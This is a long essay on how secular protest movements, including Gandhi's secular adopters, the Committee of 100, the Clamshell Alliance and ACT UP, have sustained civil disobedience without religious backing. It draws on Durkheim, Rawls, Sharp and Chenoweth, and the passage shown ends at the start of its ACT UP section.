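# How secular movements sustain civil disobedience without a religious tradition

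## What religious traditions have given people who break the law for a cause

Civil disobedience is deliberate, open and nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change a law, a policy or a practice. Scholars usually trace the name to Henry David Thoreau, the American writer who refused for years to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, and was jailed for it in 1846. He defended his refusal in a lecture and then in an essay, which was given the title "Civil Disobedience" only in 1866, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, a survey of the philosophical debate, also includes Gandhi's Salt March in British India, the suffragists who cast illegal ballots and the sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters in the United States.

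Much of the best-known civil disobedience began in churches or relied on them. Ministers led large parts of the American civil rights movement, and congregations housed it and helped pay for it. Movements without a church behind them include the AIDS group ACT UP, the climate movement Extinction Rebellion and, in the 2020s, a few small groups that want to halt the development of advanced AI. Some of their members have also gone to jail, lost, and had to decide whether to carry on. To understand how they manage this without a religious tradition, we first need to know what such a tradition provides.

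### The boundaries of the term

Petitions, speeches, boycotts and authorised marches are normally lawful forms of protest. The same people may use them to send the same message as civil disobedience, which differs in that it breaks the law. A protest can become unlawful without anyone planning it, as when police order a peaceful crowd to disperse and the crowd stays.

Direct action means acting on the target itself, for example by blocking a door, instead of asking an authority to act. It can be legal or illegal, so it overlaps with civil disobedience. A student who sat at a segregated lunch counter did both, since she occupied the seat in dispute and broke the law to do it.

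Philosophers distinguish between direct civil disobedience, which breaks the law being protested, and indirect civil disobedience, which breaks a different law. Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, was direct because she opposed the ordinance she broke. Anti-war protesters who occupy a government building are using the indirect kind, since they have no objection to the trespass law they break. People protesting about AIDS, the climate or AI have mostly had to use indirect disobedience, because nobody can disobey a government's failure to act.

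Most accounts of civil disobedience rule out violence, but they disagree on what counts as violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars include any damage to property, others treat such damage as a separate category, and others allow minor damage when the message is clear, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive and therefore violent, but he accepted fasts that put moral pressure on an opponent. Some writers also expect decorum, which helps explain why critics have refused to call certain ACT UP protests "civil". Those protests were open and nonviolent, but also loud, angry and rude.

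### Four things a tradition can supply

The first is moral authority, the standing that makes outsiders take a lawbreaker's claim seriously even when they dislike the act. In April 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. was in jail in Birmingham, Alabama, for parading without a permit, and a group of fellow clergymen had called his campaign "unwise and untimely". In his reply, the *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), King argued from beliefs they shared. He wrote that a just law agrees with the moral law or the law of God, and he cited Augustine for the view that an unjust law is no law at all. A clergyman could hardly deny that there was a law above Alabama's, even if he disputed how King applied the principle to segregation.

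In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail," King gave secular arguments alongside his religious ones. He wrote that a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but does not bind itself, or if the minority had no vote in making it. Nobody can tell from the text alone which kind of argument moved its readers.

A ritual is a repeated, formal, shared act that expresses what a group holds important and binds those who take part. Prayers, hymns and vigils are rituals, and so are funerals. In August 1964 mourners gathered for James Chaney, a young civil rights worker whom members of the Ku Klux Klan had murdered along with two colleagues. The three had been investigating the burning of a Black church. *Political Funerals* (Streahle, 2026) describes how Dave Dennis, who ran the Mississippi work of the Congress of Racial Equality, was supposed to soothe the congregation with his eulogy. Instead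 he told them he was sick of funerals, blamed the federal government as well as the killers, and urged them to register to vote and talk to their neighbours. Black funerals had long served to rouse people as well as to mourn, so Dennis could make his appeal within a form that everyone present already knew.

In *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement*, the sociologist Aldon Morris (1999) lists two of these forms, freedom songs and mass meetings, among the practices that a variety of later movements adopted.

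Solidarity is the readiness of members to make sacrifices for one another and for the group. The civil rights movement required large sacrifices. Morris reports 758 demonstrations in 186 cities and at least 14,733 arrests in the ten weeks after the Birmingham confrontation. Arrests on that scale leave many people needing bail and many households short of a wage. *The Role of the Black Church in the American Civil Rights Movement* (2019) summarises Morris's account of what churches contributed: money, meeting places, an organised mass of people, and clergy who were largely independent of white society for their living. That independence mattered a great deal because no white employer could sack a minister whose congregation paid him.

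Morris calls the resources a dominated group already has its "indigenous base". His definition, as quoted in *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* (2023), covers institutions, leaders, communication networks, money, music and oratory. It doesn't require a church, but in the American South the church happened to hold most of these resources. Harris (1997), in *Religious Institutions and Black Political Activism*, notes that other Black groups and institutions contributed too.

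Religion did not always help. Activists held "kneel-ins" at segregated churches, and King's critics in Birmingham were clergymen. A white Texan wrote to King that equal rights would come eventually and that King was in "too great a religious hurry". Christians could find reasons for patience in their faith as easily as reasons for defiance, so organisers had to make the case for defiance.

Perseverance means continuing to act through failure, punishment and exhaustion, and it includes a group's reasons for continuing. Campaigners in Birmingham suspended demonstrations in return for merchants' promise to remove their humiliating racial signs, but only a few signs came down, and only briefly. The campaigners then held workshops, which King called self-purification, where they asked one another whether they could accept blows without retaliating and endure jail. King was confident that the movement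 would win, but he did not expect time alone to bring victory. In the *Letter from Birmingham Jail* he denied that progress is inevitable and said that it comes through people willing to be "co-workers with God". He cited precedents including early Christians who faced lions rather than obey certain Roman laws.

Christianity gives people who break the law for a cause the idea of bearing witness, which means showing by one's conduct what is right, whether or not anybody changes course. An act of witness still has value if the campaign fails. King also wanted results. He planned the Birmingham protests for the Easter shopping season, when a boycott would hurt most, and postponed them twice so that they would not affect a mayoral election. The duty to bear witness gave his followers a reason to continue if his plans failed.

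### Durkheim on why ritual binds

In a 1912 book about the totemic religion of Aboriginal Australians, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim offered an explanation for why singing together might make people readier to go to jail. He put rites before beliefs, whereas earlier theorists had mostly treated rites as the outward expression of beliefs. Believers say that worship makes them stronger and better able to bear hardship, and Durkheim thought this strength had to come from the practice because an idea alone could not produce it.

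Durkheim argued that people who gather and act together excite one another until each feels lifted out of his ordinary self, a state he called effervescence. They sense a power greater than themselves, and he thought they were right, because the power is the group. They cannot see the group working on them, however, so they attribute the feeling to a god or a totem, which becomes sacred. The feeling fades when they go home, so they have to repeat the rite. He explained mourning the same way. A death threatens the group, which presses its members to weep together, and the weeping restores their confidence.

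None of these benefits depends on a god existing. Durkheim saw no essential difference between Christians marking the events of Christ's life, Jews remembering the exodus from Egypt and citizens commemorating a new legal order. If he was right, ritual can bind a secular movement together without theology.

Durkheim thought that people will not perform a ceremony if they see no reason for it, and he doubted that anyone could deliberately revive a dead tradition. In his own example of secular ritual, the French revolutionaries created a cycle of holidays to keep their principles alive, but the holidays lapsed when the enthusiasm did. That case could mean that ritual expresses commitment but cannot sustain it. Durkheim's evidence does not settle the question, because he generalised about all religion from other people's field reports, mostly on one continent. Later researchers have tried to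 test directly whether secular rituals bind people.

### Secular justifications

Lawbreakers who cannot cite a divine law must still give outsiders a reason. The American philosopher John Rawls gave one in a text reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He assumes a nearly just democracy whose citizens largely share a conception of justice. The lawbreaker appeals to that conception and tells the majority that it is violating its own principles. Religious doctrine may support the appeal, but the appeal cannot be based on it. The shared conception serves much the same purpose as the law of God in King's letter, because the audience already accepts it as a standard.

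Rawls argues that civil disobedience should address a substantial and clear wrong, preferably a breach of equal basic liberties such as the right to vote. Ordinary political appeals must have failed, though protesters need not have tried every one. Where several minorities have equally strong cases, they should coordinate so that the total amount of lawbreaking does not damage a just constitution. The act must be nonviolent and public, with fair notice, and the lawbreaker must accept the legal consequences. Rawls treats accepting punishment as a guarantee of sincerity, writing that "we must pay a certain price to convince others".

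The demand for a clear wrong rules out civil disobedience over many issues. Rawls thought most economic policy a poor object for it, because judging such policy takes statistics, speculative theory and "plain hunch". Disputes about drug approval, carbon emissions or the dangers of AI often require similar judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this disagreement from the 1980s. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that anti-nuclear protest concerned policy and so could not be justified in this way, and Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy. Critics also point to the abolitionists, who set out to change what the majority thought was just and could not simply appeal to it.

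Democratic accounts justify civil disobedience as a response to faults in the political process. A vote may have ignored an issue, or powerful interests may have controlled the debate, and lawbreaking can force the question back into public argument. David Lefkowitz adds that a losing minority might have won with more time or resources, so it keeps a right to contest the decision after the vote, by suitably restrained disobedience if necessary. Defenders of these accounts agree that the act must improve democracy but disagree about how much pressure that allows. Jürgen Habermas would permit only persuasion, while Robin Celikates accepts massive disruption and even the destruction of property, but not paramilitary confrontation.

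A lawbreaker who appeals to individual conscience has less to prove. Kimberley Brownlee derives a right to civil disobedience from a right to object out of sincere conviction, and it covers people whose cause is mistaken. Dworkin thought that a person may be right to follow her conscience against a doubtful law, and that the state keeps its right to punish her but should usually be lenient. Conscience is a weak source of authority because anyone can appeal to it, including an official who refuses a marriage licence to a same-sex couple. The appeal shows outsiders that the lawbreaker is serious but gives them little reason to think she is right.

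Across all these positions, philosophers disagree about whether lawbreakers must act openly and accept punishment. Dworkin and others reject requiring advance notice, because police would stop a trespass that activists had announced. Several writers think it is enough for lawbreakers to take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after covertly copying secret files on American surveillance. King wanted the law broken "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". The historian Howard Zinn disagreed about the penalty. He argued that if the disobedience was justified, the punishment is a further wrong, which people may also protest. William Scheuerman doubts, on more practical grounds, that anyone can reasonably demand that people facing very long sentences accept them.

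A defendant may argue necessity, the legal defence that breaking a law was justified because it prevented a greater harm. This is easy to argue for someone who smashed a car window to rescue a suffocating child. It is harder for a protester who blocked a road, because she has to show how the blockade helps prevent a much more distant harm. Brownlee argues that states should accept the defence when disobedience is a reasonable and restrained response to threats to people's basic needs.

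These arguments all concern authority, and they do not come with songs, a building or money. Rawls remarks that people who act together politically develop bonds of loyalty, then sets the matter aside. Perseverance is probably harder to supply. A protester whose case rests on persuading the majority has a weaker case each time the majority is unmoved, and Rawls thought it unwise to use the right to disobey where it would only provoke harsh retaliation. One can answer that disobedience seems most justified when a government has stopped listening, but someone facing a third jail term needs a motive to continue as well as a justification.

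### What to ask of a secular movement

We can therefore ask four questions about Gandhi's secular admirers, ACT UP, Extinction Rebellion, and the groups now protesting against AI. Where did their moral authority come from? What rituals did they use? How did they hold people together? And what kept people going when they were losing?

A movement can be secular as an organisation and still have religious members. Gilmour (2024), in *Civil disobedience as performative truth-telling*, calls Extinction Rebellion a secular movement, but the movement includes a group named Christian Climate Action, whose members have gone to prison for what they call public witness. The faith that such members bring with them may be part of the reason a secular movement lasts.

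## How Gandhi's methods were adopted by people who did not share his faith

Mohandas Gandhi, the Indian lawyer who led campaigns of lawbreaking in South Africa from 1906 and later against British rule in India, thought that nobody could practise his method fully without a living faith in God, but many people have tried. An atheist village worker argued the point with him in person, and Western writers recast the method as a technique that anyone could learn. In the 1970s American activists used a version of it against a nuclear power station, organising themselves in ways they had learned from Quakers and Spanish anarchists.

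### Satyagraha as Gandhi understood it

Gandhi called his method satyagraha, which means holding on to truth. In *Non-Violent Resistance* (1951), a posthumous collection of his articles, he bases nonviolence on the argument that nobody knows the absolute truth, so nobody is competent to punish another person for error. Someone who thinks a law unjust must instead wean the lawgiver from error by patience, which means accepting suffering rather than inflicting it. The resister petitions first and, if that fails, breaks the law openly and invites the penalty.

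Satyagraha included both civil disobedience and non-cooperation, which meant withdrawing help from the state. Gandhi thought whole populations could practise non-cooperation safely, but he wanted to reserve lawbreaking, at least at first, for a few people who already obeyed the law willingly. He reached this view after 1919, when he called on Indians to break the law before they were ready, an error he named his "Himalayan miscalculation". He explained that a man who lights his bicycle lamp only to avoid a fine has not yet earned the right to judge which laws are unjust.

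He also had a psychological reason for accepting suffering. In 1925 he spoke to volunteers at Vykom, in the princely state of Travancore, who were trying to open the roads around a temple to people whom caste Hindus considered untouchable. He told them that appeals to reason had failed against an old prejudice that people defended on religious grounds, but that "suffering opens the eyes of understanding". He asked the volunteers to assume their opponents were as honest as they believed themselves to be, and admitted that he had found this hard the day before.

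People learned Gandhi's methods by living together. His ashrams were religious communities whose members took vows. The constitution of his Sabarmati Ashram, first drafted in 1915 and now online at Bucknell University, lists truth, nonviolence, chastity, control of the palate, non-stealing, poverty and physical labour among its observances. The Vykom volunteers got up at half past four, prayed for half an hour, swept, drew water, and took turns at the barricades. They also spun cotton. In one week for which they sent Gandhi figures, they each spun an average of 867 yards of yarn a day. Gandhi conceded that spinning had no apparent connection with untouchability, but he valued this chore as a ritual that exercised humility, patience and persistence.

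Gandhi's rules of 1930, published shortly before the Salt March, set out what resisters owed one another. The solidarity they required was severe, since the movement promised its members little in return. A resister had to harbour no anger and to protect an official from assault even at the risk of his own life. He could leave his unit, but while he stayed he had to obey its leader, even when an order seemed foolish, and appeal afterwards. He was not to expect the movement to support his family while he was in jail, but to entrust them to God.

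By 1939 Gandhi had put "a living faith in God" first on his list of qualifications. The following year he wrote that without it all other training was likely to fail at the critical moment. Several other parts of his method depended on belief. He called it an article of faith that love could convert anyone, and he demanded chastity partly because he thought sexual restraint conserved a vital energy. But the argument from fallibility, openness, training and the willingness to go to jail do not depend on belief in God.

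Gandhi's response to defeat is the hardest part of his method to put in secular terms. He promised that victory was certain for people who had a just cause and an endless capacity for suffering, and who avoided violence, in which he included violent thoughts. No failed campaign could disprove this, because the failure could always be blamed on someone who had been angry or had stopped too soon. Such a belief can keep people going for decades, but it also makes it hard for them to discover that their plan is a bad one.

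### Whom one may fast against

Gandhi restricted fasting more tightly than any other method. In 1926 a correspondent asked whether a creditor might fast at the door of a rich debtor who refused to pay. Gandhi replied that this would be intimidation. He said that nobody could use satyagraha for personal gain, and that a person could fast only against "one's nearest and dearest" and for their good, never against an opponent.

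Gandhi later restated his limits on fasting in terms of relationships. The person fasting had to have a real association with the person he was trying to move, and that person had to be directly connected with the wrong. Gandhi approved when a man named Fulsinghji fasted against the villagers of Moth over their treatment of low-caste neighbours, because Fulsinghji had served both groups for years. When a missionary suggested that Gandhi's own fasts were coercive, he answered that they coerced only as the love of a parent or child does. That defence works only if there is some love to appeal to, which probably explains why he ruled out fasting against opponents.

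Gandhi also required that a fast be a last resort and that the person fasting have worked for the cause, have some experience of fasting for spiritual purification and not be attached to success. In 1946 he added that anyone planning a fast connected with satyagraha should get his written permission. He thought most fasts were mere hunger strikes, which would become ridiculous if repeated too often, and he advised the target of an unworthy fast not to give in even if the faster died. He judged himself by the same rules. In 1939 he fasted against the ruler of Rajkot, a small princely state, and asked the Viceroy to intervene. He later called that request a sign of anger and impatience that had tainted the fast.

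A secular hunger striker can follow Gandhi's rules about relationships and about fasting only as a last resort, but she cannot treat the fast as a prayer, and Gandhi believed there was "no real fast without prayer".

### An atheist in the ashram

Goparaju Ramachandra Rao, known as Gora, was a Brahmin from southern India who lost his job as a college lecturer in 1940 for teaching atheism. He moved to a village and worked against untouchability. Gora writes in *An Atheist with Gandhi* that he held a dinner there every full-moon night, where forty or fifty people of all castes paid one anna each and ate together. He thought atheism helped because people were more willing to leave their place in society once they stopped believing that God or fate had assigned it.

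Gandhi wrote to the atheist Gora in 1941 that "atheism is a denial of self" and declined to meet him. When they met in 1944, Gandhi said he ought to fast because atheism was spreading, and Gora replied that he would fast against Gandhi's fast. In March 1945 they talked for more than an hour. Gora described destitute people he had seen during the Bengal famine, who died beside shops full of food without trying to take any. He blamed a philosophy that taught both the starving and the shopkeepers to accept what God had given them. Gandhi answered that he could not say his own theism was right or Gora's atheism wrong, that results would decide, and that he would help.

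Gandhi used to say that God is truth, but he came to prefer "Truth is God". In a 1942 article, reprinted in *Truth is God*, he called this the maxim that let him see God face to face. The new wording let anyone who served truth count as a worshipper, whether or not they would use that word, whereas the old one presupposed belief in God.

Gandhi was willing to change religious wording for people who objected to it. When Gora's daughter decided to marry a man from an untouchable caste, Gandhi offered to hold the wedding in his ashram and to say "in the name of Truth" instead of "in the name of God". The bridegroom could live there and sit through the prayers without reciting them. Gandhi had already said in 1925 that the Indian National Congress, the main independence party, could drop God from its pledge if members objected. In 1946 he offered an alternative that asked for help from a power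 "which we may or may not call divine". Gora rejected even this because he thought any such power would again subordinate people to something outside their control.

Gandhi was willing to work with atheists, but he believed that he himself needed faith. In April 1946 he wrote to Gora that there was a "fundamental difference" between them, because Gora consciously ignored God while Gandhi consciously relied on God. In 1944 he had made a practical case for belief to D. Ramaswamy, a young graduate who worked with Gora. He warned that without a living faith to sustain him, Ramaswamy would be disappointed when failure came, and might turn against the work and regret the well-paid posts he had refused.

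Gora's life is some evidence against that warning. He lost his career, many of his relatives shunned him, and he and his co-workers were often in jail between 1942 and 1944, during the Quit India campaign. He was still working from his Atheistic Centre in 1950. But one man's persistence is weak evidence about movements, and he wrote down most of the conversations from memory after Gandhi's death. K. G. Mashruwala, the Gandhian editor who introduced the book, thought that Gora succeeded because villagers saw a righteous man who would suffer for them and paid little attention to his creed. If Mashruwala was right, an atheist can earn moral authority through visible sacrifice, just as a believer can.

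### Satyagraha as a technique

Westerners faced a different difficulty from Gora, an Indian in Gandhi's own circle, because Gandhi's explanations assumed ideas they did not share. Richard Gregg, an American lawyer who had spent seven years in industrial relations, lived in India for nearly four years from 1925 and studied Gandhi's campaigns there. In *The Power of Non-Violence* (1935), he set out to explain the method in "modern Western concepts and terminology". He left aside the moral beauty of nonviolence, which he did not consider himself competent to discuss, and tested the idea against psychology, military strategy and economics.

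Gregg's best-known concept was "moral jiu-jitsu". An attacker expects either fear or a counter-attack. When the victim instead accepts the blows calmly, the attacker loses his moral balance, becomes unsure of himself and starts to worry about what onlookers think. Prayer plays no part in this explanation. The victim does need great self-control, and Gregg ended his book with chapters on self-discipline and group training.

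Richard Gregg's *The Power of Nonviolence* draws most of its examples from Gandhi's campaigns, but it opens with Hungarians who refused to pay Austrian taxes in the nineteenth century. Gregg admitted that they showed some "violence of inner attitude". By Gandhi's standards that should have made the campaign fail, yet Gregg treated Hungary's constitution of 1867 as a remarkable success for nonviolence. If he was right, people can make the method work while hating their opponents. He did not mention another possible explanation, that Austria's defeat by Prussia the year before had left the emperor in need of a settlement.

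Gregg's account of Vykom has a similar weakness. He describes volunteers standing in floodwater up to their shoulders until the Brahmans gave in and opened the road to everyone. The political scientist Mary Elizabeth King later found, in *Gandhian Nonviolent Struggle and Untouchability in South India* (2015), that the campaign ended in a compromise with the government that left one of the roads closed, and that few high-caste opponents had a change of heart. Western readers therefore learned the theory that suffering converts opponents partly from a case in which it had rarely done so.

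Krishnalal Shridharani went further than Gregg. He had marched with Gandhi to the sea in 1930, and he wrote *War Without Violence* (1939) as a doctoral student at Columbia University. The book presents satyagraha as a sequence of steps, from negotiation and agitation through an ultimatum to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, and compares its demands for organisation and discipline with those of war. Shridharani thought the religious language largely served Gandhi's personal needs and publicity, and he expected the method to do well in the West. An early review in VQR, an American literary quarterly, recommended the book even to readers with no sympathy for Gandhi's religion.

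Those readers included a new generation of African American scholars and activists, who took up the book in the 1940s, according to *Activist, Scholar, Dandy*, an essay from SAADA, an archive of South Asian American history. James Farmer and Bayard Rustin later said the book influenced the founding of the Congress of Racial Equality in 1942, according to Indiaspora, a diaspora organisation. Many of the group's founders were Christian pacifists, so Shridharani's secular manual reached the civil rights movement through religious people, who added their own faith to it.

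### Deming and Sharp on power

By the late 1960s many American radicals thought that nonviolence had failed. The writer Barbara Deming, who had been jailed for protesting for civil rights and against nuclear weapons, answered them in her essay *Revolution and Equilibrium* (1968). She did not ask them to love their enemies. She agreed that appeals to conscience were too weak on their own and that oppressed people needed power, but "to resort to power one need not be violent". Strikers, boycotters and people who block a road all use a kind of force.

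Deming described nonviolent action as the use of two hands. With one hand the activist refuses to cooperate and makes the opponent's life difficult, and with the other she reassures him that she will not injure him and that he will have a place in the society she wants. The reassurance makes it harder for him to justify striking back, so she can put more pressure on him than she could if he feared for his life. Gandhi wanted resisters to love their opponents, but Deming's argument requires only that they respect the opponent's rights as a person and show that respect.

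Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with conscription during the Korean War, removed even more of the religion from Gandhi's approach. His three-volume *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) catalogues 198 methods, from petitions to parallel governments. Its theory starts from the premise that a ruler has no power of his own. He needs soldiers, clerks, engineers and taxpayers, and he needs most people to believe he has a right to command. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest, a sense of duty or a lack of confidence that they could do otherwise. None of these makes obedience inevitable, and if enough people keep refusing to obey, he cannot govern.

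Sharp's case for nonviolence depends on what happens when a ruler tries to frighten resisters back into obedience. If they fight, they choose the kind of contest in which the state is strongest, and they give soldiers a reason to stay loyal and bystanders a reason to stay away. If they neither fight nor give in, repression may turn the ruler's own supporters against him, an effect Sharp called "political jiu-jitsu" after Gregg. Resisters therefore need discipline, which they can get from training, clear instructions, good leadership and confidence in one another. Faith may help some, but Sharp pointed out that most people in the historical campaigns he studied were not pacifists.

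This is the clearest statement of strategic nonviolence, which means refusing violence because nonviolent methods are thought to work better. Principled nonviolence means refusing it because it is wrong, whatever the results. The contrast predates Sharp. A pamphlet from the Pacifist Research Bureau, an American group active during the Second World War, had already discussed nonviolence by necessity and nonviolent coercion separately from satyagraha. Sharp's work made it possible to study the first two at length without taking a position on satyagraha.

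Critics say that he made obedience look too much like an individual choice. A worker who stops obeying may lose her house, and people often cannot see which of their daily acts support a system. The peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that some rulers do not depend on the people they oppress and would be glad if they left. These people have little cooperation to withdraw, so they must persuade somebody the ruler does depend on. Protesters outside a weapons base or a power station are usually in this position, because the owners need neither their labour nor their goodwill.

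### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

Sharp argued mainly from cases, so a sceptic could cite counterexamples. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

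Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan attributed the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to participation. Old people, parents and the cautious can join a boycott, but few of them will join a guerrilla army. Soldiers are also more likely to have relatives and neighbours in a large, varied crowd, which makes them hesitate to shoot. Chenoweth later drew on the same data to claim that participation by 3.5 per cent of a population is enough for a campaign to win.

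Critics have questioned how comparable the violent and nonviolent campaigns are. Nonviolent movements that collapse early may leave no record, which would inflate the success rate. People may also choose nonviolence where the government is already weak. Chenoweth and Stephan classified each campaign by its main method, but *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, by the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), showed that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots and stone-throwing. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for the effectiveness of unarmed mass movements than for that of strict nonviolence.

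In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Only 8 per cent of violent revolutions had succeeded since 2010. To explain the decline in nonviolent success, Chenoweth pointed to smaller crowds, a reliance on street demonstrations at the expense of strikes, more violence at the fringes of movements, and governments that had learned how to respond.

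These numbers are weak evidence about people who break the law in a democracy to change a policy, because the sample left out reform movements, including the American civil rights movement. Campaigners against AIDS, carbon emissions or AI can take some encouragement from the account of why large numbers of participants matter, but they cannot assume that the 53 per cent figure applies to them.

### When nonviolence seems to fail

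An activist who refuses violence only because she thinks it works less well may change her mind after years of failure, and she has no principle against violence to stop her. Believers in principled nonviolence have long made this objection. It matters in practice too, since a founder of the protest group Stop AI later broke with nonviolence.

A strategist can reply that the failure of nonviolence does not show that violence would succeed. By Chenoweth's figures, violence has had a lower success rate than nonviolence in every recent decade. This is a good answer to someone who is merely impatient, but it is less likely to persuade someone who thinks her case is exceptional, or that the disaster she fears is so large that even poor odds are worth taking.

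A better reply starts from Deming's point that nonviolence also reassures people. It reassures opponents and bystanders only if they believe it will last. Gandhi made the same point in 1921, when he wrote that civil disobedience was impossible until every English person felt as safe in India as at home. A group that keeps violence in reserve loses this advantage at once, so it has a strategic reason to rule violence out in advance and to mean it. But a good reason for making a promise may not feel like a reason for keeping it when that becomes hard. Groups therefore need something besides the argument, such as an oath, a training course, or friends who would be appalled if members turned to violence.

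The political theorist Karuna Mantena thinks the contrast misrepresents Gandhi. In *Another Realism* (2012), she reads him as a political realist who expected conflict and domination and judged actions by their likely consequences, including their effects on how people feel. In her chapter *Competing Theories of Nonviolent Politics* (2023), she argues that Gandhi and King tied ethical practices such as self-discipline and suffering to political strategy. The Vykom talk fits this reading well, since Gandhi recommended suffering there as a method that would work where argument had failed.

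If Mantena is right, secular activists who keep the tactics but drop the discipline have given up part of the strategy. Sharp advised keeping the discipline for strategic reasons, but his advice does not show that activists can do so without Gandhi's beliefs. The historian Ramachandra Guha recalls in *Gandhi's Faith, and Ours* that he once told Gandhi's grandson, the philosopher Ramchandra Gandhi, that he wanted to follow Gandhi without the "spiritual baggage". The grandson answered that Gandhi would not have been the Mahatma without his faith. That is surely true of Gandhi himself, but whether his method also requires his faith depends on what happened to people who tried to use the method without sharing that faith.

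Religious commitment did not reliably prevent violence. Gandhi suspended campaigns because his followers had rioted, and he wrote in 1939 that all his past movements had been "more or less tainted". His faith gave him a reason to stay nonviolent even in defeat, but he could not persuade everyone who marched with him to adopt it.

### Bertrand Russell and the Committee of 100

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was Britain's best-known unbeliever. He was not a pacifist and had supported the war against Hitler. In 1960 he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which organised large lawful marches. He concluded that newspapers were ignoring the marches and that a nuclear war might come before ordinary persuasion worked. That October he resigned and helped to launch the Committee of 100, whose hundred members, including the playwrights John Osborne and Arnold Wesker, would share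 legal responsibility for mass civil disobedience. The committee was never wholly secular, because Russell launched it with Michael Scott, an Anglican priest who had worked against apartheid.

Britain's anti-nuclear Committee of 100 would not act until 2,000 people had pledged to take part. On 18 February 1961 several thousand people sat down outside the Ministry of Defence in London, and Bertrand Russell fixed a declaration to the door. The police arrested nobody that day, but they arrested 826 people at a second sit-down near Parliament on 29 April. On 12 September a magistrate jailed Russell, who was 89, and more than thirty other committee members who refused to promise good behaviour. On 17 September crowds filled Trafalgar Square despite a police ban. Police arrested 1,314 people there and about 350 more at the Holy Loch submarine base in Scotland.

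Russell's age and fame, and the sight of the state imprisoning him, gave the committee much of its moral authority. He appealed to human survival rather than to a higher law. Anyone could understand the claim that millions of people might die, but it also led people to expect quick results. The committee had few rituals apart from the sit-down, and it recruited most demonstrators through individual pledges, so many of them sat beside strangers and went home alone.

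This made the committee vulnerable when the government changed its response. The committee planned to block several air bases on 9 December 1961, but the authorities charged six organisers under the Official Secrets Act beforehand. Turnout was well below what the committee had hoped, though police made about 850 arrests. A court sentenced five of the organisers to eighteen months in prison and the sixth to a year. The committee survived until 1968 but never again drew crowds like those of September 1961. Its members had expected each sit-down to be larger than the last, and they had not agreed on a reason to continue once the numbers fell.

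### Seabrook and the affinity group

The Clamshell Alliance, which tried to stop a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, paid much more attention to how its members treated one another. Local residents and experienced activists founded it in July 1976. On 1 August police arrested 18 people who walked onto the construction site, and on 22 August they arrested about 180. For the next occupation the alliance required every participant to take nonviolence training and join an affinity group, a small group of people who know one another, train and act together, and support those arrested.

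Spanish anarchists used the term *grupos de afinidad* (affinity groups) for the small circles of friends that made up their federation in the 1920s and 1930s. The groups suited them because members who trusted one another were hard for police to infiltrate and needed no central command. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin described these groups to young radicals in the 1960s. Many of the Spaniards had been armed, but Americans adopted their form of organisation without the weapons, much as Gregg and Sharp had adopted Gandhi's tactics without his religious faith.

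Quakers contributed the training and the method of making decisions. Barbara Epstein's history of the American direct action movement, *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991), traces consensus in the Clamshell Alliance to two staff members of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Movement for a New Society, a network with Quaker roots in Philadelphia, taught similar methods across the country. Trainees acted out arrests and confrontations, some playing the police, and practised staying calm. Each affinity group sent a spokesperson to a larger council, which looked for a decision that nobody would block.

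On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the site. Police arrested 1,414 of them the next day, and the state held most of them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks because they refused to pay bail and insisted that everyone be released without it. Their affinity groups, each made up of about a dozen friends, helped them organise in detention. They held meetings, ran workshops, sang and negotiated together, and many came out more committed than they went in. Supporters outside looked after their jobs and children. Similar alliances soon formed against power stations elsewhere, including the Abalone Alliance in California.

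After its earlier success, the alliance planned another occupation for June 1978, and some members wanted to cut the fence that now surrounded the site. They did not consider damaging a fence violent, but others did, and local residents feared it would lose the campaign their neighbours' support. The state attorney general then offered the alliance legal use of part of the site for a weekend if everyone agreed to leave afterwards. With little time to consult the affinity groups, the coordinating committee accepted, and some 20,000 people attended a peaceful, lawful rally.

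Many members were furious because they thought a few leaders had broken the rule of consensus in a movement that claimed to have no leaders. Epstein's account suggests that the alliance did have leaders, but had never admitted it or given anyone the authority to decide in an emergency. Those who wanted stronger action formed a separate coalition, which tried to cut through the fence in October 1979. Police drove them back with clubs and tear gas, and the alliance did not regain its earlier strength.

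In business meetings, Quakers seek consensus by waiting in silence for guidance, and a clerk judges the "sense of the meeting". They believe that God has one will for them and that any member may perceive it, so a lone objector deserves patience and has a duty to consider that she may be mistaken. The Clamshell Alliance kept the objector's power to block a decision but had no shared belief that there was one right answer to find. When its members wanted different things, they had no particular reason to expect that more discussion would lead to agreement.

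The owners finished one of the two planned reactors, which began commercial operation in 1990, and cancelled the other. Delays and rising costs had bankrupted the main owner by then, and protest was one of several causes. Affinity groups and consensus meetings spread beyond the campaign that had popularised them, and activists with no connection to Quakers or anarchists learned them as the usual way to prepare for arrest.

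## ACT UP and the use of grief, anger and expertise in the AIDS crisis

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987. By then AIDS had killed about twenty thousand Americans, most of them gay or bisexual men, and President Reagan had not yet given a speech on AIDS policy. Like the Clamshell Alliance, ACT UP trained people for arrest and relied on affinity groups. But many of its members expected to die of AIDS within a few years, so they could not wait long for results.

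### Meetings, training and arrests

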